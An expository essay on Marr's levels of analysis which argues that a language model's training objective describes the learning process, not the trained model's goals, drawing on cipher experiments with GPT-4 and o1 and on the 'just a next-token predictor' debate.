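# Why a training objective does not describe a model's goals at the computational level

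## Marr's levels of analysis and the training of a neural network

David Marr was a British neuroscientist who argued that to understand an information-processing system, we have to describe it at three levels. The highest, which he called the computational level, describes what function the system computes and why that function suits its task. Cognitive scientists have used his scheme since the early 1980s to study vision, language and reasoning, and some researchers now apply it to artificial neural networks, including the large language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. These researchers often use the training objective, the quantity that training raises or lowers, as the computational-level description. For example, because developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text, they take that prediction to be the model's goal.

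The inference from a training objective to a model's goals links the quantity that developers optimise to the function that the trained network computes, and links both to any outcome that the finished system steers towards. Checking these links requires an understanding of Marr's levels and of how training produces a network's behaviour.

### Three levels and a cash register

Marr developed his levels of analysis because he was disappointed with how little his own earlier theory and recordings from single brain cells could explain. The theory treated the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in learning movements, as a large and simple memory for motor skills. Marr (1982), in *Vision*, recalled that even if the theory was right, it gave little help to anyone who wanted to program a mechanical arm. The recordings had a similar limitation. Neurophysiologists had found cells that seemed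 to respond to the sight of a hand, but finding such a cell did not explain how to build a hand detector or why a brain would need one. He compared this to trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers, which make sense only once we understand aerodynamics.

Marr saw the need for an analysis of the task that was separate from any machinery that performs it. *Representing Visual Information* (Marr, 1977) distinguished only two levels, "what is being computed and why" and how the computation is carried out. His example was the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies. A mathematician can define the transform without mentioning any method for computing it, and several quite different methods can compute it, some on digital computers and some with optical equipment. *Vision* divided the "how" in two, making three levels, which Marr explained with the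 example of a supermarket cash register.

At the computational level, the register performs addition. It maps each pair of numbers to its sum, such as 3 and 4 to 7, regardless of how it stores the numbers or works out the answer.

The algorithmic level covers the representations and the procedure. Thirty-seven can be written as 37, as XXXVII or, in binary, as 100101. The procedure depends on this choice, and multiplication, for example, is much easier in Arabic numerals than in Roman ones. Cash registers usually work with decimal digits, add the units first and carry when a column exceeds nine.

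The implementation level describes the physical parts. A child with a pencil may follow the same carrying procedure as the register's wires and transistors. Marr also mentioned a machine, built from Tinkertoys (a children's wooden construction set), that plays tic-tac-toe by a standard unbeatable method.

The three descriptions constrain one another only loosely, and some facts call for one rather than another. The afterimage from staring at a light bulb has mainly to do with the physical mechanisms of the eye. But a satisfying account of the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations, also has to mention that the drawing has two perfectly good three-dimensional interpretations. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) point out in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr’s Three Levels of Analysis* that Marr meant levels of analysis, not levels of organisation. All three descriptions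 concern the same machine, and the higher ones do not describe larger pieces of it.

So much for what the register computes. Marr wanted a separate argument for why it computes that. A register could multiply the prices, after all, and the reason it should not lies in what shoppers and shopkeepers regard as a fair bill. He put their expectations into four constraints:

1. **Zero.** Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing along with something costs the same as buying the something.
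2. **Commutativity.** The order in which the goods reach the cashier makes no difference to the total.
3. **Associativity.** Sorting the goods into two piles and paying for each pile separately makes no difference either.
4. **Inverses.** Buying an item and returning it for a refund leaves the customer having spent nothing.

Multiplication fails the first test, since an item priced at 5 together with "nothing" at 0 would come to 0. Marr held it to be a mathematical theorem that the four constraints define addition, which is therefore the right operation. He thought it important that this theory contains separate arguments about what is computed and why, and that the constraints determine the operation uniquely. Uniqueness strengthens the argument about why, because anyone who knows the constraints of fair billing, and knows that the machine meets them, also knows what the machine computes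 without looking inside it.

Strictly speaking, the four rules also permit operations other than addition. For example, a till could cube both prices, add the cubes and take the cube root. This would satisfy the rules on zero, order, grouping and refunds, but the till would charge about 4.50 for two items priced at 3 and 4. A further rule, that any number of one-penny items costs that number of pence, excludes this operation. An item at 3 pence then costs the same as three penny items, and an item at 4 pence the same as four, so by associativity the two together cost the same as seven. The omission does not undermine Marr's method, because any shopper would accept the extra rule. But it shows that a list of requirements can look complete to a careful author and still permit functions he did not intend.

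The constraints come from the shop, so inspecting the register's gears or circuits would not reveal them. Bechtel and Shagrir take this to be distinctive of the computational level, where explaining why a mechanism computes a particular function requires looking outside it, to the environment and the tasks that need doing there. Their example from the brain is a brainstem network that receives signals coding how fast the eyes are moving and sends out signals coding where the eyes should be. The network integrates its inputs, which means it adds up a rate over time to give a total. It computes this function because the distance an eye has moved is the integral of its velocity. A network that multiplied or factorised its inputs would send the eyes to the wrong place because of how eyes move, whatever the neurons are like.

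Shagrir and Bechtel, in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, complain that philosophers have mostly neglected this half of the theory. Rival readings treat the computational level as a statement of the task, a piece of pure mathematics or a sketch of a mechanism. Marr's wording also invites confusion, because the first question he lists for the top level in his summary chart is about "the goal of the computation". The goal of the register's computation is a correct total, but nobody supposes that the register wants one.

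### How a network comes to compute anything

Engineers who design a cash register choose addition and then build a machine that adds, but nobody chooses the function of a large neural network this way. Engineers choose its architecture, which is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers called weights. Large language models have billions of them. The network first turns its input into numbers. Each layer then multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, sums the products and passes the sums through simple fixed functions, and after many layers the network produces an output. The same architecture with different weights computes a different function. The weights are random at the start, so the output is noise, and training searches for better weights.

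Developers guide the search with a loss, a number that measures how bad the network's outputs are on a set of examples. They lower it by gradient descent, which the online tutorial *Understanding AI* sets out as a short loop of code. The computer runs the network on some examples and calculates the loss. For each weight, it calculates how quickly the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. These rates together are the gradient. It then shifts each weight a little in the direction opposite to the gradient. If the loss would rise by 0.2 per unit of increase in a weight, and the developers have set the step size at 0.01, the update subtracts 0.002 from that weight. The loop repeats with new examples, a very large number of times in a long training run.

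The loss affects the network only through the weight adjustments made during training. Once training stops, the weights stay fixed, and the network turns inputs into outputs without calculating any loss. A language model in ordinary use has no "correct" next word to compare its output with.

Developers can also measure the loss only on the examples they have. The training distribution consists of the inputs that occur in training and how often each kind occurs. Training adjusts the weights each time a type of sentence appears, so common types change them more often than rare ones, and types that never appear don't change them at all. The network will still produce some output if a user types in a sentence of a type that never appeared, which is called an off-distribution input. The learned function is the whole mapping from inputs to outputs that the trained network computes, including its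 outputs for off-distribution inputs.

The first and longest stage of training a language model is next-token prediction, which *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) defines as predicting the next token from the tokens before it. A token is a word or part of a word. The network gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The usual loss at each position, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. This loss is zero if the probability was 1 and grows as the probability falls. The total loss is the average over all positions in the text.

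Suppose the training text contains the words "she put the kettle on the" four times, followed three times by "stove" and once by "table", and nothing earlier in the text helps to predict which word comes next. A network that gives each word a probability of 50 per cent has a loss of 0.69 every time (using natural logarithms). If it gives 75 per cent to "stove" and 25 per cent to "table", the loss is 0.29 three times and 1.39 once, an average of 0.56. If it gives 99 per cent to "stove" and 1 per cent to "table", the loss is about 0.01 three times and 4.61 once, an average of 1.16. The prediction that matches the frequencies in the text, 75 to 25, has the lowest possible average loss. That loss is still well above zero because the same words have two continuations.

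Developers call this stage pretraining. According to Aalto University's teaching page *Pre-training and Fine-tuning*, large models can train on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens from sources such as books, websites and scientific papers. Nobody has to label this material by hand, because the text already contains the right answer at every position.

### From text prediction to an assistant

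A pretrained network continues whatever text it is given. The assistants that people use have been through further training, called post-training, most of which optimises a different quantity.

Post-training commonly starts with developers collecting questions paired with good replies and training the network to reproduce the replies. The calculation can still be next-token prediction, but the target is now what someone decided an assistant should write, rather than whatever people happened to write on the internet. Developers next collect preferences by having human raters, or another model in their place, pick the better of two answers to the same request. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the target in the first case as a curated answer and in the second as a ranking of candidate behaviours.

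Developers have two main ways to turn raters' rankings into a number that gradient descent can work on. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they first train a separate network, the reward model, to predict which answers raters prefer. Its score serves as the reward in further training, which makes high-scoring answers more probable. A later method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the language model on the ranked pairs of answers themselves. In both methods, the objective usually also penalises large departures from a reference model, typically a copy from before this stage, because a network that drifts too far may stop producing plausible language. Even within this one stage, then, training trades off what raters prefer against closeness to an earlier model.

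For some tasks, a computer program can assign the reward directly, by checking the language model's final answer to a mathematics problem or running its code against a set of tests. Training then makes successful attempts more probable. The model trains on text it wrote itself, and an answer that passes is rewarded even if the working behind it is unlike human writing. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes post-training as split into two largely disconnected tracks, with automatically checked reward for mathematics and code, and preference methods for open-ended requests, which no program can mark.

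The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that improvements in capability increasingly come from these later stages, known as post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. The publisher O'Reilly gives practitioners a rough guide to where a model's faults come from. If a model gets a historical fact wrong, the error probably comes from the pretraining data. If it is condescending, refuses a reasonable request or fails to use a tool when it should, the fault comes from post-training. Someone who knew only about next-token prediction could not explain this second group of faults.

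The stages of training also overlap. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that it has trained Claude on chat transcripts in which the model advises users about ethical dilemmas, on reinforcement learning environments with tools, on documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow, and on fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably. The documents and stories resemble ordinary pretraining text in form, but Anthropic wrote them, or had a language model write them, to change how the assistant behaves. It found that the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. We therefore cannot tell from an objective's form what its designers used it for. Because an assistant like this is the product of several objectives, anyone who wants to infer its goal from the training objective must first specify which objective they mean.

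Even if a network has only one training objective, or we have chosen one of several, we still have to ask whether that objective is the model's goal. Ku and colleagues place the training objective at Marr's computational level because humans wrote it and so understand it well, while the resulting system's behaviour is much harder to understand. That reasoning is sensible, but "goal" has two senses here. It can mean the goal of the computation, as with the cash register, which implies no aim on the machine's part. It can also mean a goal of the system, an outcome that the trained system steers towards, so that it acts differently when a different action would bring that outcome about.

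The second sense matters a great deal for judging safety. If the loss did give the system's goal, developers could read their own training code to learn what a model would pursue in situations they had never tested. Otherwise, even an excellent training score does not tell them this. Anthropic does not claim to have settled the question. *Claude's Constitution* says that training is "still far from perfect", that a given version of Claude could turn out to have harmful values, and that the company may be imposing restrictions it would regret if it could better verify whether Claude is trustworthy.

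## The case for reading a model's goal off its training objective

The inference from a training objective to a model's goal has two premises and two conclusions:

1. A computational-level description tells us what problem a system solves.
2. Training optimises a network to solve one problem, which its developers have written down exactly as the training objective.
3. So the training objective is the network's computational-level description.
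4. So the training objective states the model's goal.

Researchers rarely write out all four steps. Ku and colleagues place the training objective at the computational level and stop at step 3. Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, likewise calls the computational level of language models "clear enough", because developers train the models to predict the next token and judge them by how well they do it. Step 4 usually appears when readers treat the goal of the computation as a goal of the system.

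The inference looks strongest when compared with testing. People can ask a language model to do almost anything, so no finite set of tests will cover its behaviour, while the objective is short and exact. The objective also helped to cause the behaviour we want to explain, since training set the weights by reducing the loss. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, compare this process with natural selection. On one philosophical account, a toad's visual state has the function of detecting flies because toads with that state caught more flies. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a pattern of weights gets its function in a similar way, from its part in reducing the loss. They don't think it matters that mutations are random whereas gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. A defender of the inference could even say that this difference helps,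 because a directed search should fit its product to its target more closely than a random one.

Ku and colleagues argue that knowing the ideal solution to the training problem is useful even though real networks only roughly approximate it, because departures from the ideal then need an explanation at one of Marr's lower levels. One such departure is that GPT-4's estimates of the probability that an event will happen and the probability that it won't systematically fail to add up to 100 per cent.

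This may make the approach too flexible. If we count successful predictions in favour of the training objective and attribute every failure to the algorithmic level, no result could count against step 3. A fair test requires deriving a prediction from the objective in advance, preferably one we would have no other reason to expect.

### Deriving a prediction from the objective

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) derived such a prediction in *Embers of Autoregression* (autoregression is another name for next-word prediction). They predicted how two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, would fail at tasks that seem unrelated to guessing the next word.

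Their method draws on rational analysis, which the psychologist John Anderson set out in 1990. To explain a behaviour, the researcher specifies the system's goal, its environment and the limits on its computing power. The researcher then works out what a system well adapted to this problem would do, and checks whether the real one does it. Biologists reason about animals in much the same way. Clark's nutcracker buries thousands of seeds and digs them up months later, so it should have a good memory for places. It does beat the scrub jay, a relative that relies much less on stored seeds, in tests of spatial memory.

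McCoy and colleagues adapted Anderson's three factors to language models as the training task (next-word prediction), the training distribution (internet text) and the architecture (a neural network). They left out post-training, although they accepted that a complete analysis would need it. They conjectured that next-word training shapes a model's basic nature more than post-training does, because it is much longer.

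Their running example is rot-13, a simple cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "owl" becomes "bjy". The decoder moves each letter back 13 places, which requires no judgement about which messages are likely.

A next-word predictor meets the same task as a question about probability: given this coded text, which message is most likely to follow? By Bayes' rule, the answer depends on two factors:

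P(message | code) ∝ P(code | message) × P(message)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate message fits the code, and the second measures how common that message is as text, whatever the code. For someone who knows the cipher perfectly, the first factor is zero for every message except the correct one, so the second makes no difference. But a network has usually learned the cipher only approximately, so several candidates keep some probability, and the second factor can determine which is most probable.

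One test sentence was a question about people building "a bridge of their owl". In rot-13, "owl" is "bjy" and "own" is "bja", so the two differ by a single letter. Suppose, to make up some numbers, that the network treats the coded word as 50 times more probable if the message says "owl" than if it says "own". Suppose it also treats "own" as 1,000 times more common than "owl" after "a bridge of their". Then "own" is 20 times more probable overall (1,000 / 50), and GPT-4 did write "own".

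McCoy and colleagues say explicitly that their analysis is at Marr's computational level. They argue that because the problem combines these two factors, a system that solves it imperfectly should behave as if it weighed them, whether or not it stores and multiplies them internally.

They predicted that models would do better when the correct answer is likely text, even in tasks where likelihood should be irrelevant. They also predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on equally difficult rare ones. They expected the likelihood of the input to matter less, because it affects only how much training the model has had with that input.

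### The tests on GPT-4 and its successors

The team chose eleven tasks, most of which a short, fixed procedure can solve. To vary how likely the answers were, they took 100 sentences from Global Voices, an online news service, and used another language model to replace some words with unlikely ones of the same length. The new sentences were grammatical but odd, such as "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" They shuffled the words of these sentences to make a third, ungrammatical set. For the cipher, they checked that the coded inputs were about equally likely in all three sets, so that only the likelihood of the answers differed. Language models read tokens rather than letters and might have failed for that reason alone, so the team also gave them a spelling test. GPT-4 spelled 99.9 per cent of the words correctly.

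The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in 2023 for the most and least likely answers. Ku and colleagues report the counting figures, and the rest come from McCoy and colleagues.

| Task | Likely answer | Unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing the order of words | 97% | 53% |
| Translating Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swapping "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
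| Forming an acronym | 76% | 67% |
| Counting letters (30 letters against 29) | 97% | 17% |

Counting 29 letters is no harder than counting 30, but people write the number 30 much more often. To rule out the size of the number as an explanation, McCoy and colleagues compared common numbers with their immediate neighbours on both sides, and models were still much more accurate on the common ones. Models also did worse on rare versions of a task. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When the researchers asked it to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, a formula with no common use, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

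The models' wrong answers are better evidence for the Bayesian argument than their scores. Many things could make an odd sentence hard to decode, but the argument also predicts that the model will write the nearest ordinary sentence instead. When the team changed one word in each sentence to a similar-looking but unlikely one, as with "owl", both models wrote the ordinary version more often than the correct one. With a rare cipher that shifts each letter ten places, which GPT-4 could barely decode, it sometimes produced famous quotations, including the beginning of Hamlet's "To be, or not to be" soliloquy for a message about a university professor.

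McCoy and colleagues claimed only that one kind of problem was harder than another for these models, without saying that either kind was impossible. This was prudent, since the accuracy figures soon went out of date. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. o1 did much better overall, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely answers to 92 per cent for the most likely.

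The performance gap between common and rare tasks seemed at first to have disappeared in o1, but it returned when the researchers made the problems harder, for instance by asking the model to sort words that all began with the letter i. They also measured difficulty by how much text o1 generated while working on a problem. The model was almost perfect at forming acronyms from either the first or the second letters of words (100 and 99.9 per cent), but it used far more tokens on the second task, which is rarer. The researchers concluded that such an analysis must consider every type of optimisation that developers have applied to a system. OpenAI had not published the details of o1's training, so the researchers had to assume that it included a good deal of next-word prediction.

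Later work with ciphers finds similar effects. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that models including GPT-4o did better on messages made of English words than on messages made of nonsense words. GPT-4o's accuracy stayed steady from the first letter to the third only for English words with a shift of three. The paper suggests that GPT-4o may have memorised those pairs of words and codes.

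In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave three small models from Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2 families random strings of letters and asked which of 26 possible shifts had produced them. The strings contained no evidence for any answer, so an unbiased model would assign every shift the same probability. All three models clearly favoured some shifts, as we would expect from the Bayesian argument. But the favoured shifts differed between models, even though all three were trained partly on next-token prediction. The models also differ in data, architecture and post-training, any of which could be responsible. We could not have worked out any one model's biases from the objective alone.

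None of these experiments tested the strongest models of 2026. A model that decodes every message correctly would show no difference in accuracy, so researchers would need harder problems or another measure, such as the number of tokens used, to find out whether the bias persists.

These results support step 2 of the inference, read as a claim about causes. Training a network to predict the next word leaves it with tendencies that persist when people use it for something else, and researchers can predict some of them from the objective. This is an achievement, given how little we otherwise know about why these models behave as they do.

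They do not support step 4, however, as the "owl" example shows. Suppose a web page contains the coded sentence followed by its correct translation. A perfect next-word predictor would put nearly all its probability on "owl", the word that comes next, and a network that put its probability on "own" would have a higher loss. So when GPT-4 writes "own", it fails at prediction as well as at the user's task. A system that steered towards accurate prediction and was able to decode the word would have decoded it. McCoy and colleagues' explanation therefore depends on the network's imperfect ability to decode the cipher and the frequencies in its training text, as well as on the objective.

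It is also hard to infer a model's training objective from its sensitivity to wording. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested 142 people and 46 language models on everyday causal reasoning. Minor changes to the questions often made both groups fail. People averaged 71 per cent, and the models' errors helped to predict the people's errors even after the study controlled for word frequency. This task differed from decoding ciphers, and the results do not refute the finding about likely answers. But the people were not trained by gradient descent on internet text, so fragile reasoning alone is poor evidence that a system is "really" a next-word predictor.

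### "Just a next-token predictor"

McCoy and colleagues used the objective to predict tendencies. Others use it to deny that a model has goals or understanding, on the grounds that it only predicts tokens. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) is typical in claiming that, at their core, these models "have no minds" but are autoregressive statistical models. This argument needs a stronger form of step 3, in which the objective completely describes what the system does.

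This argument is appealing partly because "next-token prediction" refers to two different things, which *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) distinguishes. During training, the network predicts how a real text continues, but in use it soon continues its own output. When a user asks for a new poem, there is no existing poem to predict, so saying that the model "predicts the next token" means that it produces its output one piece at a time. A system can do this and still have a goal, as a chess program does when it makes one move at a time and is trying to win.

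The computer scientist Murray Shanahan defends this way of talking more carefully. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) quotes him as saying that next-token prediction is "an engineering fact" about what a language model does. He advises keeping this fact in mind when we are tempted to say that a model "knows" or "believes" something, since we learned to use these words for people. This is sound advice, because fluent text makes it easy to imagine a speaker behind it, and knowing how the text was produced is a useful check. But in the same passage, Shanahan also says that next-token prediction is sufficient for solving reasoning problems that a model has not seen before.

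The stronger argument commits what Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call the Redescription Fallacy. This is the mistake of arguing that a system can't have some capacity merely because we can also describe its operations in simpler, less impressive terms. A piano is a collection of hammers hitting strings, but it can still produce harmony, and people think even though their brains consist of cells that fire. The argument also needs evidence that a system which fits the simpler description can't have the capacity.

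The missing premise would be true of some systems. Millière and Buckner discuss "Blockhead", a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block that answers every question by looking up a reply its makers prepared. Most philosophers agree that such a machine would not be intelligent, however good its answers. If language models only retrieved pieces of their training text, it would be correct to deny that they understand, but the reason would be how they produce their answers. A lookup table and a reasoner could both achieve a low loss on the same text, so we can't tell from the objective which of them we have.

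The available evidence counts against pure lookup. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a small network that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. The researchers then trained a second, simpler program to read the state of the board off the network's internal activity, and this program got only 1.7 per cent of the squares wrong. So training on next-token prediction had produced something like a record of the board, which means the network was doing more than repeating lists. Other researchers have suggested that the network then chooses its moves with thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general ones, so we should be careful about calling this understanding.

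Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested the denial on language. A "stochastic parrot", in the strong sense they attack, is a system whose behaviour we can explain entirely by surface statistics, such as which words tend to occur near each other. They described fictional languages with unusual rules to four models, without giving examples of correct sentences, and ran one of the models both with and without its reasoning mode. Following the rules often meant writing text that was very unlike the models' training text. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and for most rules, most models did. One model, a version of Llama without instruction training, showed the effect more weakly. These are initial results from an ongoing project, and the researchers claim only that such rule-following exists, not that it resembles human understanding.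 They also found that, although the models could follow the rules, they were still strongly pulled towards ordinary-looking text, which fits what McCoy and colleagues found.

Grzankowski and colleagues add two arguments of their own. The first is that a thing's function can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when its makers started to adapt it for children, for example by adding colours. Many people use WD-40, a product for displacing water, as a lubricant, but Grzankowski and colleagues say it has not become one, because there is little sign that its makers have changed it to lubricate better. Language models are like Play-Doh, since post-training adapts them for answering questions and giving advice.

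This is a good reply to the word "just", but it doesn't refute most of the inference. Grzankowski and colleagues also infer a system's function from what its makers optimised it for. They only update the list of objectives, much as McCoy and colleagues did after testing o1. The reply also doesn't apply to a model that has only been pretrained. Its opponents can also dispute how much post-training changes. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) notes that some researchers think reinforcement learning makes reasoning models more than next-token predictors, while others question how different it is from standard optimisation.

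Their other argument concerns explanation, and applies to pretrained models as well. A model trained to answer questions about baseball and one trained to give advice on baking both predict tokens, so token prediction can't explain why only one of them can tell us how to whisk an egg. A follower of rational analysis would reply that the training distribution is part of the analysis and explains the difference. This seems right, but it gives up the claim that the models "just" predict tokens, because the explanation now comes from the data. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a study of how models explain unusual failures, makes a similar reply to the same objection. In that study, three models with different training behaved differently as the failures became rarer, and those differences can't be inferred from the fact that all three predict tokens.

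In the clearest account of the mistake, Kelly argues that a training objective constrains a system without describing it. Describing a language model by its objective is like describing a river as gravity acting on water, which is true but does not explain the river's course. Kelly places the missing description at the algorithmic level and accepts next-token prediction at the computational level. But the objective does not fully describe a model at the computational level either. The biases that Cheng and colleagues found concern which outputs a model produces for which inputs, so they are part of the function the network computes, and they differ between models that share the same objective. If a computational-level description should say what function a system computes, the objective gives at best an approximation of that function, so step 3 is in doubt as well as step 4.

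None of this shows that language models have goals. Goldstein and Levinstein, who reject the stochastic parrot argument, think these models probably represent the world but find the evidence inconclusive on whether they have stable dispositions to act. The question is still open, and we have to answer it by examining the trained model.

### From prediction to reward

Some people use the inference to assert a goal instead of denying one. They follow the same four steps, with reward in place of prediction loss, and conclude that a model trained on reward must want reward. The success of *Embers of Autoregression* does not support this conclusion, because McCoy and colleagues measured which answers models get right and wrong. They never gave a model the chance to lower its loss by some other means, such as choosing an easier text to predict. We would need such a test to find out whether a model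 steers towards low loss.

People who worry a lot about the goals of AI systems do not necessarily accept the inference either. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that accurate prediction requires a model of the world. To predict a physics professor's answer to a new question, a system would have to work out what the professor knows and how the professor would apply it. This argument describes what very good prediction would take, but it doesn't establish that any existing model predicts that well. The page adds that reinforcement learning changes what a model does with its predictions. ChatGPT may be able to predict that a dirty joke will end in a swear word, and still give the joke a different ending because its training discouraged swearing.

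The same page says that an AI trained to be very good at prediction would probably not care only about prediction, and might end up with strange pursuits of its own. The cipher experiments can't confirm either this forecast or the claim that a model wants a low loss. The forecast is consistent with everything McCoy and colleagues found, because a system with either goal, or with none, could still write "own" when it should have written "owl".

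## Where the training objective belongs among Marr's levels

A language model's training objective is a description, at Marr's computational level, of the learning process, which is a different system from the model it produces. The two systems have different inputs and outputs, and each has its own three levels. Step 3 of the inference confuses them by using the objective as the model's own computational-level description.

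Writers can easily treat a training objective as the trained model's goal without noticing. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*, a review of image-recognition networks as models of the visual system, lists the objective function, the learning rule and the architecture as the things designers specify. It describes the objective function in brackets as "the goal of the system", where "the system" could mean either the training procedure or the finished network.

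### Two systems, each with three levels

The learning process takes in a body of text, an architecture and a set of random starting weights, and its output is a new set of weights. Call the weights θ, and write f_θ(y | x) for the probability that a network with those weights gives to the token y after the text x. The expected loss is then

R(θ) = E[ −log f_θ(y | x) ]

where E stands for the average over texts and next tokens from the training distribution. The learning process searches for weights that make R(θ) small. Developers have only a finite sample of text, so in practice they lower the average loss on that sample and hope that R falls with it.

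The training objective R is a function of the weights θ. In the trained model, θ is fixed and only the text x varies, so the model computes a function of x.

"Minimise expected loss" is a good computational-level description of the learning process because it specifies what the process does and comes with an argument for why. Developers want realistic odds for the next word, which cross-entropy rewards. If they cared only about the network's top guess, they could count wrong guesses instead. A network that gave "stove" 99 per cent would then score as well as one that gave it 75 per cent, since both would guess "stove". Like the choice between addition and multiplication for a cash register, the choice between these objectives depends on the intended use.

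Here are both sets of levels for a single language model after pretraining.

| Level | Learning process | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Computational: what | Turns training text and starting weights into weights with a low expected loss | Turns any text into a probability for each possible next token, by one particular mapping |
| Computational: why | Weights with a low expected loss predict new text from the same sources well | Facts about text, and about the model's use, that make this mapping suitable |
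| Algorithmic | Gradient descent on batches of examples | The representations and procedures that the weights carry out |
| Implementation | Training software on a cluster of chips | Software that runs the finished network, on a server or a laptop |

The computational-level entry for the trained model is vague, since every language model turns text into probabilities. A more precise entry would specify which mapping this model computes, and the training objective in the other column doesn't specify that.

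Anyone with the finished weights can run the model on another computer without the training text, the training code or any knowledge of the objective, and it will compute the same function. The function can also change while the objective stays the same. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts the discovery of "grokking" in a training run that was accidentally left going. For a long time the network had seemed only to memorise its training data, then it abruptly began to do well on examples it had never seen. Weights saved before and after this change would give two models with the same objective, data and architecture, but only the later model would generalise.

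The scheme that Ku and colleagues propose for AI seems to mix the learning process with the trained network. They put the training objective, which belongs to the learning process, at the computational level, and put artificial neurons and circuits such as induction heads, which belong to the trained network, at lower levels. (An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely to come next.) This mixture doesn't invalidate their method, but the ideal solution they compare a model with is a standard from outside the model.

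### Whether learning is a level of its own

Cognitive scientists noticed the missing place for learning before language models made it pressing. Tomaso Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, who had worked out the levels with Marr in the 1970s, called the omission of learning from *Vision* surprising. He recalled that the scheme grew out of his work with Werner Reichardt on the visual system of the fly, which distinguished circuits, algorithms and the animal's behaviour. Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation. Poggio now thought that scientists should also understand how an individual learns its computations and how a species evolves the ability to learn them. His revised list runs, from the top:

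1. Evolution
2. Learning and development
3. Computation
4. Algorithms
5. Wetware, hardware, circuits and components

Poggio admitted that any complete list of levels is arbitrary, and he printed two colleagues' disagreements at the end of the paper. Keith Nishihara thought learning has levels of its own, so he drew it as a separate column beside vision. Its computational theory, the mathematics of learning, is at the top, with particular learning algorithms in the middle and the brain's anatomical mechanisms for learning at the bottom.

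Joel Leibo went further and asked whether evolution is just one specific learning algorithm. If so, it would belong to the algorithmic level instead of forming a higher one. He also didn't see how anyone could completely describe a complex system at a "learning" level, and thought that adding such levels would radically change what "level" means.

Leibo seems right, because Marr's three levels are descriptions of one machine, and an account of the factory that makes cash registers is not a fourth description of the register. Nishihara's arrangement gives the theory of learning the proper place Poggio wanted for it, without stretching the meaning of "level". The table above is essentially Nishihara's diagram, with a language model in place of vision.

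The two columns are harder to separate in a brain, which goes on learning while it works. Developers of language models usually separate them in time, but a company could keep adjusting a model's weights while people were using it. The two systems would then run side by side, one turning experience into weights and the other turning text into probabilities. A model can also pick up a new task from a few examples in a user's message. The examples are part of the text x and the weights stay the same throughout, so this belongs to the trained model's column, even though people often call it learning.

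### The case of the Deep Q-Network

*Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) uses the Deep Q-Network (DQN) as its first example of how Marr's levels could organize disputes in machine learning. DQN is a program that learned to play Atari video games from the images on the screen.

DQN contains a neural network that estimates, for each screen s and each possible action a, how much reward the player will collect from then on. This estimate is the Q-value. For a player who always acts as well as possible, the Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation, which in a game without chance events is

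Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next screen, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and γ is a discount factor a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose an action earns 1 point, the best action on the next screen has an estimated value of 5, and γ is 0.9. The right-hand side is then 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. If the network's current estimate for the action is 5, training shifts the weights to move the estimate towards 5.5.

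Hamrick and Mohamed put the goal of producing actions that maximise reward at the computational level, with the Bellman equation as its mathematical expression. At the algorithmic level they put Q-learning, the updating method just described. SARSA, a rival method, uses the value of the action the program actually takes next instead of the value of the best next action. The implementation level includes the network's architecture, the optimiser and the store of past play from which DQN trains.

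Hamrick and Mohamed then consider the complaint that DQN doesn't really know what a paddle or a ball is when it plays Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in the air. They find two complaints here. A critic may think that the goal should include discovering objects, which DQN's goal of maximising reward does not. Or the critic may think that this type of network represents objects poorly. Separating the two is helpful, but both are about the design. A third question is whether a particular DQN keeps track of the ball after training, and answering it would require examining that network.

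Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, make this criticism in general terms. They accept that analyses like Hamrick and Mohamed's help with design decisions, but call them "orthogonal" to the question of what the network represents and which algorithms it has learned. They add that anyone who applies the levels to a trained network without interpreting it can say only trivial things. For example, the network's representations are the vectors of numbers inside it, and its algorithm is the whole calculation from input to output, which is true of every network.

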